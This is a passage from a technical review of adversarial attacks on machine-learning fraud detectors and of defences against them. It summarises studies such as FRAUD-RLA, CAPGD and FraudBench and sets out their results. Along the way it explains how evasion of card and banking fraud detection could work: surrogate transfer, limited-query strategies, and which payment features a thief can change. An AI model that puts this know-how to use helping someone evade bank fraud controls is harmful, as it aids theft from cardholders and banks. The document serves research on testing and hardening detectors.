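In a separate experiment, the researchers attacked a fraud detection system in live use. They made 44 altered frauds with a surrogate model and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction, and it accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check. This was a transfer attack, since the researchers didn't use the system's responses to improve the altered frauds.

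With only 44 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the acceptance rate is 6% to 27%. The system scored another 29 altered frauds lower than before but did not accept them. Cartella and colleagues expect that the system would have accepted more if they had aimed for a lower score on the surrogate.

For confidentiality, the paper discloses nothing about the use case, so it may not involve card payments at all. It also doesn't say what data the surrogate was trained on. If it was the operator's own data, an outside fraudster would probably do worse. The paper doesn't report how many of the 44 frauds the system would have accepted unaltered, or how it scores frauds with random changes. A fraud with a very high score will often get a lower one after any change, so part of the drop in the 35 scores may not be due to the attack's calculations. The experiment shows that examples made on a surrogate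 can get past a live fraud detector, but the success rate can't be applied to other systems.

### What a query costs a fraudster

Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the model freely, as a user of an image-recognition app can. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, ten rounds of HopSkipJump would take little more than a minute.

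For a card fraudster, every query is a real payment with a stolen card. If the bank declines the payment, it may also block the card, and if it accepts, the cardholder may notice the charge. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi et al.) therefore counts every query as an attack that either succeeds or fails. A thief would have to make about 2,250 other payments before disguising one with ten rounds of HopSkipJump, and the bank would probably block the card within the first few.

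Queries also change what the attacker is trying to measure. ZOO compares the scores of two rows that differ in a single feature. But if both are payments on the same card, the second has one more purchase in its history, so its aggregated features differ too. The attacker can't tell which difference changed the score. Using a second card doesn't help, since it has its own history.

The response may be late or unclear. If the model runs only after the payment has gone through, as in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system, the thief learns nothing about the score at the checkout and only later finds out whether the card still works. Even if the card has been blocked, the reason may be a phone call from the cardholder rather than the model's score. A system can also treat many similar queries within a short time as a sign of fraud, as Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note. Attacks that test small changes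 to a single row produce this pattern.

Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested existing attacks under the conditions of card fraud and found that a naive attack, which submits random samples, outperformed them all. One reason is that the existing attacks use most of their queries for a goal that fraudsters don't have. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start with a transaction that the detector accepts, then make it resemble the original so that a person wouldn't notice the change. A fraudster can stop once a payment is accepted, if the payment is still worth making. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) concludes that traditional attacks are ineffective against card-fraud detectors, mainly because attackers know too little, but that attacks designed for this setting can still work.

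Newer attacks need fewer queries. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a decision-based attack for tables that succeeds on over 90% of rows with "only a small number of queries per instance". The attack uses SHAP to rank the features by their influence on the model, then changes the most influential ones. However, an attacker who doesn't have the model needs further queries or a surrogate to calculate this ranking.

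An attacker who can't make many queries to the detector can use a surrogate model instead. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (2023) evaluates such transfer attacks using semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a mix of labelled and unlabelled payments. This reduces the attacker's need for labels, the hardest part of the data to get. On two real datasets, all six supervised models "largely lose their ability" to identify the altered frauds. Two unsupervised models, which look for unusual payments without learning from labelled frauds, were less affected. Making a detector hard to query is therefore not enough to protect banks that use supervised models.

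### FRAUD-RLA: an attack that counts every attempt

Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA for a fraudster who has a limited number of cards and wants as many successful payments as possible from the start. In their model, the fraudster chooses some features of a payment, such as the amount, knows others but can't change them, and doesn't know the rest, such as the card's past spending. After each attempt, the fraudster sees only whether the payment went through, and the next attempt comes with different known and unknown features.

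The earlier attacks alter one fraudulent payment at a time and start again with the next. FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find values for the controllable features that work across many payments, so each attempt informs the next. It has to balance exploration (trying new values that may fail) against exploitation (repeating values that have worked).

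The researchers tested it on simulated card payments and on the Kaggle/ULB data, against a random forest and a neural network. As a baseline, they used mimicry, in which the attacker draws the controllable values from a statistical model of genuine payments. Mimicry needs a sample of such payments, while FRAUD-RLA starts with no data. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, in per cent:

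| Data and attacker's control | Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all features controllable | Forest | 15 | 37 | 75 | 86 |
| Simulated, all features controllable | Neural network | 72 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Simulated, card and terminal history hidden | Forest | 24 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Simulated, card and terminal history hidden | Neural network | 80 | 93 | 97 | 33 |
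| Kaggle/ULB, a quarter of features controllable, half hidden | Forest | 46 | 57 | 64 | 34 |
| Kaggle/ULB, a quarter of features controllable, half hidden | Neural network | 88 | 94 | 96 | 26 |

The third and fourth rows are closest to a real thief's position. With the card's and terminal's history hidden, 28% of FRAUD-RLA's first 4,000 attempts got past the forest. The attack gained little from thousands of attempts, since the forest missed 18% of the unaltered frauds in the test data and mimicry did almost as well as FRAUD-RLA. The neural network missed about as many unaltered frauds, 19%, but 97% of the attempts got past it.

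If the fraudster loses a card with each failed attempt, attacking the forest uses up about 2,900 cards for about 1,100 successful payments. Against the neural network, the first 300 attempts use up 60 cards for 240 successes. An attack on the forest would use up far more cards per successful payment, even though the two detectors performed almost equally well on ordinary frauds.

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that forests are more robust than neural networks, but they don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a neural network adds up evidence from all the features, so a well-chosen transaction amount can outweigh a suspicious history. A tree that tests the history first may classify the transaction as fraud whatever the amount. This would also explain why the attack did so much better against the forest, at 75%, when the fraudster could also set the history.

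The gap was even larger on an artificial dataset with 16 features and two well-separated classes. Both detectors caught nearly all unaltered frauds. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features and half were hidden, about 3% of attempts got past the forest, compared with 96% for the neural network.

The forest did worse on the Kaggle/ULB data, where between 64% and 91% of the first 4,000 attempts got past it, depending on how many features the attacker controlled. These results are harder to apply to real fraud because the columns are anonymised and the researchers chose the controllable ones at random, so any of them may depend partly on the card's history.

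The detectors in these tests were also simpler than real ones. Lunghi and colleagues balanced all the datasets, so that half of the payments were frauds, because the balance doesn't directly affect their attack, but it does affect the detector. On the simulated data, the forest's precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.82 imply that it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At the fraud rate of the Kaggle/ULB data, that would be around 30 false alarms for every fraud caught. A bank would probably have to raise the threshold, which would let more altered frauds through.

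Other simplifications help the attacker. A single rule represented the investigators' rules, rejecting any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme values in the training data. The fraudster always got an immediate and correct answer, could make 4,000 attempts without the number raising an alarm, and faced a detector that was never retrained. None of the features were categories, such as the type of merchant. Lunghi and colleagues say that, for such reasons, FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any real system, and they present it as a tool for testing detectors.

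## Which altered transactions are valid and within a fraudster's control

Most attacks on fraud detectors change a row of numbers directly, but a fraudster can change that row only by making payments. An altered row is a real threat only if it meets three conditions. It must be a feasible example, meaning it obeys the data's rules and so could be a real record. The fraudster must be able to produce it using the features they control. Finally, the fraud must still be profitable.

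The €480 purchase at an electronics shop can fail any one of these tests while passing the other two:

| Change to the row | Obeys the rules | Within the thief's control | Still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's category becomes 60% electronics and 40% groceries | No | Yes | Yes |
| The card's average payment last week rises from €30 to €200, and its total spend rises to match | Yes | No | Yes |
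| The amount falls from €480 to €2 | Yes | Yes | No |

A thief can choose the shop, but each shop has only one category. Another card may have the history in the second row, but the thief can't change this card's history. Anyone can make a €2 purchase, but it probably wouldn't cover the price of the stolen card number.

Images have few rules of this kind. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) call fields with many such rules "constrained applications", give bank fraud detection as an example, and warn that attacks designed for images are hard to adapt to these fields.

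### Building the rules into a gradient attack

Simonetto and colleagues, who developed CAPGD, sort the rules into four kinds. Boundary rules limit a feature's range, and type rules specify whether it is continuous, a whole number or a category. Relationship rules link several features, and immutability rules list the features the attacker cannot change. The first three kinds concern feasibility and the fourth concerns control. In loan data from the platform Lending Club, they identified ten relationships and treated 19 features as immutable because the lender sets them.

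The simplest way to satisfy the rules is to run an ordinary attack and discard the rows that break any of them. This works badly when a rule is an equation. For example, a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month must have a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack that changes the amount and the instalment separately will almost never produce a matching pair, so the filter discards nearly every row.

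CAPGD uses the rules during the attack, in two ways. It subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule:

L(x) = loss(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

Here ω stands for one rule. The penalty is zero if the row obeys the rule and grows as the row gets further from obeying it. For example, if the rule is that a card's largest payment in a week can't exceed its total spend that week, a row with a largest payment of €500 and a total of €450 could get a penalty of 50. The gradient of L then points towards rows that the model misclassifies and away from rows that break rules.

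The second device, repair, handles rules of the form "this feature equals that formula". After every step, CAPGD overwrites the feature with the value of the formula. If a step lowers the loan to $9,800 and raises the instalment to $340, repair sets the instalment to $325.50. The attack then calculates its next step from a row that satisfies the rule.

CAPGD also carries part of each move into the next and runs from two starting points, the original row and a random one nearby. An altered row counts as a success only if it fools the model, obeys every rule and stays within the budget.

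Simonetto and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to measure each one's contribution. On the loan data, CAPGD cut the accuracy of a network called TabNet from 67.4% to 6.3% with repair after each step, but only to 30.4% without it. Repair made almost no difference on phishing addresses and intensive-care records. The phishing rules are inequalities and if-then statements, which the repair step doesn't address. On the intensive-care records, the adaptive step size mattered more. Without it, TabNet's accuracy under attack was 42.3% instead of 10.2%.

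The gradient-based attack CAPGD fooled none of the five networks on a fourth dataset, network traffic with 360 rules. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined it with MOEVA, an earlier search method that needs no gradients. MOEVA keeps a population of altered rows, mixes and mutates them, and favors those that fool the model, change little and break few rules. It cut TabNet's accuracy on this dataset from 96.1% to zero, but two other networks lost no accuracy.

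The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines CAPGD and MOEVA. It tries CAPGD first because CAPGD is fast, then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. CAA ran up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. Djilani and colleagues used it in 2025 to test transfer to tree models.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks. For networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict robustness to attacks that obeyed them. A bank that chose a model using the first kind of test could therefore pick the wrong one. The benchmark needed real data with known relationships between columns, and only five public datasets qualified, none of which contains card payments.

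### Repairing a card type

Models usually store a category as a group of columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column for the value that applies and a 0 in the rest. With the columns in the order Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover, a Visa card is (1, 0, 0, 0).

A gradient attack treats these as four ordinary numbers. With ε = 0.1, it might produce (0.9, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which doesn't describe any card. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* lists three ways such a group can become invalid: a value other than 0 or 1, more than one 1, or no 1. The usual repair sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0, which here restores the original (1, 0, 0, 0).

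With ε = 0.1, the attack can't change a Visa into another type of card. The Visa column can't fall below 0.9 and no other card-type column can rise above 0.1, so repair always restores the original category. Changing it would require an ε of at least 0.5. But a thief with several stolen cards can easily use a Mastercard instead, and can also choose a different type of shop. Combining a small ε with this repair therefore rules out some of the easiest changes for a real fraudster.

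### FraudBench: the same attack under four sets of conditions

Zeng and colleagues designed *FraudBench* to measure how much the treatment of rules and control affects the results. They ran attacks under four protocols:

- **A, no rules.** The attack may change every feature within the budget, and every altered row counts.
- **B, filtering.** The attack is the same, but a checker afterwards discards rows that break a rule.
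- **C1, repair.** The attack repairs the row after every step.
- **C2, repair and control limits.** The attack also leaves alone every feature that the attacker cannot change.

The benchmark uses the three payment datasets described in the first section and about 1.34 million Lending Club loans, a fifth of which ended in default. Its models are a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. The benchmark also covers defences.

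For the neural network, Zeng and colleagues used ten steps of CAPGD with ε = 0.1. They describe the attack in protocols A and B as unmodified CAPGD, but it enforced no rules there, unlike the published version. The low counts in those protocols therefore don't show that the original CAPGD fails. A "feasible flip" is an altered row that obeys all the rules and changes the model's decision. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack, followed by the number of feasible flips, both averaged over three runs:

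| Data (PR-AUC before the attack) | A: no rules | B: filtering | C1: repair | C2: repair and control limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (0.308) | 0.105; 3.7 | 0.306; 3.7 | 0.105; 2,071.0 | 0.105; 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (0.433) | 0.075; 0 | 0.433; 0 | 0.079; 93.7 | 0.412; 4.3 |
| Sparkov (0.626) | 0.005; 0 | 0.626; 0 | 0.440; 17.0 | 0.501; 13.0 |
| Kaggle/ULB (0.683) | 0.598; 0 | 0.598; 0 | not run | not run |

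On the loan data, filtering leaves 3.7 feasible flips, while building the rules and control limits into the attack gives 2,832.3. The low number is little evidence about the model, because an attack that ignores the instalment formula almost always violates that formula. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, any small change to a category column breaks a rule, so the filter rejected every row. Zeng and colleagues conclude that filtering measures how wasteful an attack is but can't show whether a model is safe from an attacker who respects the rules.

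On the loans, control limits increased the number of feasible flips but hardly changed the total number. With repair alone, 73.2% of the flips were feasible, which implies about 2,830 flips in all. The repair step dealt with the instalment but not with every other rule, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The control limits probably stopped the attack from changing the features in those other rules, so all of its flips became feasible.

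The limits also didn't reduce the damage. The PR-AUC was 0.105 with or without them, about the lowest possible value when a fifth of the loans default. This means nearly every bad loan scored below nearly every good one. The features that a borrower can state, such as the loan amount and income, were enough to reverse the ranking.

On IEEE-CIS, control limits cut the feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3 and restored most of the PR-AUC. Zeng and colleagues explain that this model relies mainly on features the attacker cannot change. However, they call their limits for this dataset conservative, and with ε at 0.1 the attack also could not change the card type or any other categorical field. The 4.3 figure therefore applies to a thief who can make only slight changes to a few numerical fields.

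### What the FraudBench counts leave out

On the Kaggle/ULB data, the attack flipped no decisions, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset to save computing time and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about 49 frauds in the Kaggle/ULB sample, ten of them in the test set. No successes against ten frauds would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Pooling three runs with different frauds would lower that limit to about 10%. The PR-AUC before the attack also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.19).

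The definition of a flip is also too broad, because it counts every changed decision, including a genuine payment that the model starts to flag and a missed fraud that it starts to catch. Only a flagged fraud that passes after the change is an evasion. By contrast, Simonetto and colleagues attacked only rows of the critical class, such as phishing addresses, that the model had classified correctly.

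Some of the decisions flipped in *FraudBench* were probably not evasions, so the flip counts don't measure successful frauds. On Sparkov, Square Attack flipped 163 of the neural network's decisions, but the test set has only about 155 frauds, and the network would have missed some of those before the attack. Altering genuine payments to look fraudulent also lowers the PR-AUC, although no fraudster would gain from it, so the fall in PR-AUC may exaggerate the danger.

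Gradient attacks don't apply to XGBoost, so Zeng and colleagues attacked it with Square Attack and, in some cases, HopSkipJump:

| Data | Square Attack: PR-AUC | Flips | Altered rows that are feasible | PR-AUC after filtering | HopSkipJump: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle/ULB | 0.774 | 0.7 | 100% | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.037 | 109.3 | 3.2% | 0.548 | 0.060 (two runs) |
| Loans | 0.179 | 290.3 | 24.3% | 0.360 | 0.185 (one run) |
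| Sparkov | 0.109 | 102.7 | 19.5% | 0.678 | not run |

On the Kaggle/ULB dataset, the success of an attack depends heavily on how much it may change each feature. Square Attack, limited to 0.1 standard deviations per feature, flipped two decisions in three runs. HopSkipJump, for which Zeng and colleagues state no limit, reduced the PR-AUC to about the level of random scores. XGBoost may resist tiny changes on this dataset, but it is not immune to attacks in general.

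HopSkipJump also gives a further hint that the attacks altered genuine payments. It moves a row only just across the decision boundary. An altered fraud just below the threshold would usually still score higher than almost every unaltered genuine payment, and the PR-AUC would stay high. It could fall to 0.002 if the attack had also pushed genuine payments above the threshold. (A large jump in the tree model's score at the boundary could have a similar effect.)

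Zeng and colleagues report that filtering changes which model ranks first. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first without rules and XGBoost ranks first after filtering. But filtering removes most of the attack. The neural network's PR-AUC after filtering was 0.432 on IEEE-CIS and 0.625 on Sparkov, compared with 0.433 and 0.626 before any attack. The ranking after filtering therefore mostly reflects how well the models work on ordinary payments.

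*FraudBench* did not run Square Attack with repair or control limits, so it does not show what an attacker limited to valid changes within their control could do to boosted trees, which many banks use.

### Why an altered row may match no payment

Limits on what a fraudster can change treat each feature as either free or fixed, but aggregated features are neither. The bank calculates them from the card's history, often including the new payment. The fraudster can't set them independently, but changing the payment amount also changes any aggregates that include it.

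Suppose that a stolen card has made two payments of €30 in the past week. With the €480 purchase, its weekly total is €540 and its average payment is €180. A logistic regression gives the amount a weight of 0.003 per euro, the total −0.001 and the average −0.003. The negative weights mean that it trusts cards with high regular spending. An attack may change each feature by up to €100:

| Row | Amount | Weekly total | Average payment | Drop in logit |
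|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €480 | €540 | €180 | – |
| Each feature changed separately | €380 | €640 | €280 | 0.7 |
| The same, with the average repaired | €380 | €640 | €213 | 0.5 |
| Total and average held fixed | €380 | €540 | €180 | 0.3 |
| Real payment of €380 | €380 | €440 | €147 | 0.1 |

The thief gets one-seventh of the unrestricted attack's apparent effect. Repair makes the average agree with the total, but a total of €640 would require €260 of earlier payments, and the card has only €60. Holding the total and average fixed is also invalid, because both must fall when the amount does. Only the last row describes a payment this thief could make. Holding the averages fixed would be correct if the bank left the current payment out of them.

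Standard attacks return a row of aggregated features, but a customer can submit only a raw transaction. To use the row, the fraudster would have to find a transaction that the bank's system turns into exactly those values, and often none exists because the values of linked features conflict. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the main obstacle to using standard attacks against banks.

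They avoided the problem by choosing values only for the raw features that a fraudster controls and calculating the aggregated features from those. This guarantees that every altered row corresponds to a real transaction. They then evaluated the result with a surrogate. They tested the approach on about a million transfers from a bank's online customers, with synthetic frauds added because the data contained only legitimate transactions.

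The six target detectors included a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and BankSealer, a system in use at the partner bank. Carminati and colleagues report evasion rates of 60% to 100%, depending on the detector, though a few of the detailed results are as low as 45%. Knowing more about the detector did not greatly help the attacker unless they knew everything. The rate was 100% with complete knowledge, because the attacker then has a copy of the detector and submits only the transactions that it passes.

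The evasion rates are hard to compare without knowing how many ordinary frauds each detector missed. BankSealer caught only 11.5% of the ordinary synthetic frauds in the validation data, so evasion rates of 75% to 95% against it provide almost no evidence of the attack's effectiveness. Carminati and colleagues tuned the other detectors but kept the settings that the bank's analysts had chosen for BankSealer. The random forest results are more informative because that detector caught 96.2% of the ordinary frauds. About 60% of the evasive frauds still got past it when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

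These results show that restricting an attacker to real transactions is not enough to make a detector safe. But the attacker had considerable advantages, including another set of bank transactions for training the surrogate and a month of each victim's history. The detectors also screened bank transfers. A thief who has only a card number would usually know much less about the victim's spending.

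Changing one of the anonymised components in the Kaggle/ULB data can also produce an impossible transaction, because it alters many original columns at once. In the earlier example of weekly spend and weekly number of purchases, both measured in standard deviations, the second component is their difference divided by √2. Lowering it by 1 while holding the first component fixed means lowering spend by 0.71 standard deviations and raising the number of purchases by 0.71 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is four purchases, the number of purchases must rise by 2.8, which is impossible because it has to be a whole number.

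Researchers can't check for such contradictions in V1 to V28 because the publishers withheld the weights. *FraudBench* records all altered Kaggle/ULB rows as feasible, but only because it had no rules for them.

### Whether the change has to escape notice

Researchers who attack image classifiers keep changes small so that a person won't notice them, but researchers disagree about whether this makes sense for payments. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet and colleagues (2019) wanted to alter rows without a human reviewer noticing. Their attack, LowProFool, accounts for each feature's importance and balances success against how noticeable the change would be. Cartella and colleagues had a similar aim.

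Lunghi and colleagues, in *FRAUD-RLA*, see no need for fraudulent card payments to look natural to investigators, who see very few payments that the detector has not flagged. If the bank reviewed one in a thousand of the payments that pass, making a fraudulent payment look perfectly natural would lower the risk of discovery by at most 0.1 percentage points. The cardholder is more likely to notice the fraud, and will object to an unknown €480 purchase however natural it looks to the bank.

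In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that "imperceptible" isn't well defined for tabular data. They ask whether anyone would notice a payment of $200 becoming $201, or an Android phone becoming an iPhone. They add that a bank should also worry about a thief who raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 and still evades detection.

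Simonetto and colleagues argue that an altered transaction's appearance deserves some concern, citing work with a major bank in which manual checks could stop attacks that had fooled the model. They concede that nobody had tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility on people or compared them with one another. For their own attacks, they used the length of the change because it is the established measure.

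The disagreement comes partly from considering different systems. A loan officer may read every application above a certain size, so a borrower has reason to keep the application plausible. Card transactions are screened automatically, and people have little chance to look at them, so there is a weaker case for requiring changes to be imperceptible. A small ε is then also hard to justify, because it rules out halving the amount, which is easy for a thief, but allows small changes to the card's history, which may be impossible.

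### Putting a price on the change

Kireev and colleagues replace the limit on distance with a limit on money. They give every change a cost, c, which can differ between features and between directions. If a thief makes several changes, the costs add up. A successful attack brings a gain, g, and its utility is

u = g − c

The attacker goes ahead only if the net gain u = g − c is at least some margin τ, where g is what the fraud is worth and c is the cost of altering the payment. The attacker can therefore spend at most g − τ, so the budget varies by payment and grows with the fraud's value.

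Suppose a thief needs both a different device, which costs $5, and a different type of card, which costs $20, for a payment to pass the detector. After spending this $25, the thief makes $175 on a $200 payment but loses $5 on a $20 payment. A test with a fixed cost limit of $30 would count both payments as successful attacks. It would also exclude a $2,000 payment that needs $100 of changes, even though the thief would make $1,900.

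This approach handles categories more sensibly than an ε limit does. It treats a switch from Visa to Mastercard as a single change with a price, even though two columns each move by a full unit. In their tests on IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change only three features: the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. *FraudBench* could not make changes of this kind at ε = 0.1. The two studies therefore test nearly opposite attackers on the same data, and a model that looks safe in one study could fail in the other.

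Kireev and colleagues' attack searches through feasible rows by changing one feature at a time, each time picking the change that lowers the fraud score most per dollar. If a new device lowers the score by 0.10 for $5 and a new card type lowers it by 0.15 for $20, the attack changes the device first, because that lowers the score by 0.02 per dollar, compared with 0.0075 for the card type. The attack needs only the model's scores, so it works on XGBoost as well as on neural networks. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one did not raise the success rate on IEEE-CIS.

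A bank doesn't know exactly what a change costs a fraudster, but Kireev and colleagues point out that it needs only a lower bound. A model that withstands attackers with those costs also withstands attackers with higher ones. Their framework can also include the risk of discovery by subtracting the expected loss from the fraudster's gain. This offers a way to settle the argument over imperceptibility case by case, by valuing disguise at the money it saves the fraudster.

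The cost model omits some expenses that matter in card fraud. It covers the changes to the final row but not the thousands of score queries the search makes. Kireev and colleagues also assume the gain stays the same whatever the attacker changes, although lowering the amount is the obvious way to make a payment less suspicious. They report that dropping this assumption made little difference to their results.

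They also avoided features that depend on one another, so their attack doesn't cover the aggregated features that change with the amount. *FraudBench* has rules and control limits but no prices, and Zeng and colleagues themselves recommend adding monetary budgets. A test of all three conditions on card payments would start from the raw payment, recalculate every aggregated feature after each change, and count an evasion only if the thief made a net profit.

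## Defences and what they cost

The most studied defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which a bank attacks its own model during training and teaches it to flag the altered frauds. This makes the detector harder to evade, but usually a little worse at classifying ordinary payments. Other defences have smaller drawbacks, but most of them stop only one kind of attacker.

### One round of adversarial training

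Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training rows. Adversarial training replaces each row with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of average [ max over x′ in B(x) of J(θ, x′, y) ]

B(x) is the set of rows the attacker can reach from x, such as all rows within ε of it, and y is the correct label. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the rows that attack produces.

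The three-feature logistic regression from the section on gradient attacks has weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and a constant of −1. With a decision threshold of 0.6 and an ε of 1, one round goes as follows:

1. Take a fraud from the training data, (2.5, −1, 1). It scores 0.86, so the model flags it.
2. Attack it with FGSM. The altered row is (1.5, 0, 0), which scores 0.55 and passes.
3. Label the altered row as fraud and take one training step. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight rises from 0.80 to 1.14 and the constant from −1 to −0.77. The other weights stay the same because the altered row has zeros there.
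4. Score the altered row again. It now gets 0.72, so the model flags it. The next round attacks the new model.

The same step can cause a false alarm. A genuine payment at (1.2, 0.1, −0.2) scored 0.46 before the round and 0.62 after it. Real training data also contain many genuine payments, which push the weights back, so the final model is a compromise between catching altered frauds and passing genuine payments.

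The bank has to repeat the attack because an example that fools one version of the model may not fool the next. It needs to alter only the fraudulent payments, since a thief gains nothing by making a genuine payment look fraudulent.

### Results on the public datasets

Zeng and colleagues trained their neural network on CAPGD examples with the same budget as in their tests, 0.1 standard deviations. The attacker had to obey the data's rules and control limits, except on the Kaggle/ULB data, which have none. The table gives the PR-AUC, and its last two columns show two simpler defences discussed below:

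| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping | Attack, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Kaggle/ULB | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

On the loans, adversarial training recovered all of the performance lost to the attack, and the result barely varied between runs. The gain of 0.041 on IEEE-CIS is less certain, because the scores varied across the three runs with standard deviations of 0.033 and 0.023. The attack lowered the undefended network's score by only 0.021, so the defended network did better under attack than the undefended one did without it. Adversarial training may simply have produced a better model of ordinary payments, as regularisation sometimes does.

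There was no gain on the Kaggle/ULB data, where there was little to defend against because the attack had not changed any decisions.

Zeng and colleagues don't report how the defended networks perform without an attack, so we don't know how many more frauds the networks miss because of the defence. They also tested the networks against the attack used in training, which is the easiest case for the defence.

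### Feedzai's method: from raw fields to derived features

In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) developed a method for aggregated features at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Their attack changes only the raw fields of a fraudulent transaction, then updates the derived features to match.

The attacker can change the amount, the time, the location, the network address or the card. Some of the resulting updates to totals and counts are exact. If a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of 100, lowering that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150. Switching to a new card resets the count of the card's recent payments to 1.

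Changing a payment's time is harder, because different payments then fall within the past hour or week. For features based on many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value at the new time. For features based on few payments, such as those of a single card, they trained separate models to predict the new value from the original row and the size of the time shift. They removed the features that these models predicted badly, which did not significantly reduce the detector's performance.

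They also assigned each change a number of points, based on interviews with fraud experts. A new network address uses 3 points, a new location 4, a time shift up to 18 and a new amount up to 26. A new card number uses 33, and an entirely different card uses 49. A limit on the total points determines how strong the attacker is.

The data came from a payment network and are not public. They contain about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The true rate is lower because the sample included every card with a fraud but only 5% of other cards. The detector was a set of boosted trees, trained on ten weeks of payments and tested on the last six. In each round, Melo and colleagues altered 5% of the training frauds and updated the detector until it stopped improving, then attacked it again.

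Performance here is the average recall over all settings that flag at most 1% of genuine payments. Without an attack, the original model scored 0.42. Moderate attacks reduced its score by about 30%, and the strongest made it no better than guessing. The adversarially trained models avoided most of this damage. Without an attack, they scored 4% to 7% lower than the original, so they missed two or three more frauds in every hundred at the same rate of false alarms.

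A model trained against attacks of up to 30 points, too few for a new card, resisted small attacks better than models trained against stronger attacks. A bank therefore has to decide which attacks it most wants to stop.

Melo and colleagues ran the most realistic test of adversarial training on card payments so far. However, their attacker used the same kind of search as in training and could see the model's scores. They did not test examples transferred from a surrogate model.

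### Training against a thief who wants a profit

Kireev and colleagues built a training method from the prices they assign to changes. Their search attack can take seconds per payment, which is too slow for training, where every round needs thousands of examples. They therefore use PGD and let it change a category gradually. If switching to a different card type costs $20, a row that is half Visa and half Mastercard costs $10. No such card exists, but the rows PGD can reach include every real row the attacker can afford to produce.

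The training budget can also depend on the value of the payment. To defend against a thief who only needs to break even, the model trains against changes costing up to $2,000 on a $2,000 payment, but only $20 on a $20 payment. Kireev and colleagues report that training with the same budget for every payment can make a model less robust against attackers who pursue the most valuable ones. Models trained with value-based budgets did well against both these attackers and attackers with the same budget for every payment. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work on boosted trees.

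### Retraining tree models on altered rows

Banks that use tree models can generate adversarial training examples with an attack that needs no gradients. Rajhans and Khawarev did this in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), using Square Attack on data about phishing addresses and network traffic. They altered training rows by up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, enlarged the training set by a quarter with the altered rows, and retrained the models once. They measured robustness as accuracy averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3.

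On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its accuracy on unaltered rows fell by only 0.001. On the network traffic, a random forest's robustness rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the full budget was still only 7%.

The score of the forest for phishing addresses fell from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev think the training budget was too large for a model that was already fairly robust. Chance may also have contributed, because each figure comes from a single run on 300 rows, and the same undefended forest scored 0.793 in another of their tests.

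### Trees that choose their splits for the worst case

A bank can also change how each tree is built, instead of adding altered rows. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method. An ordinary training algorithm chooses the split that best separates the training rows as they are. The robust version allows for an attacker who can push any row within ε of a split to the other side. It scores each possible split by how well it would separate the rows after the most harmful of these moves, then picks the split with the best score.

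In an example with ten points, one split classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker could cause every one to be misclassified. The robust tree instead uses a split that classifies only seven correctly, but does so whatever the attacker changes.

Finding the exact worst case is too slow, because every row near the split could end up on either side. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues instead use the worst of just four cases: no rows move, all the nearby rows move left, they all move right, or they all swap sides.

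The average change needed to fool a model that tells handwritten 2s from 6s rose from 0.064 to 0.315, for pixel values between 0 and 1, with almost no loss of accuracy. The results on tabular data were weaker. On a genetics dataset, the required change rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

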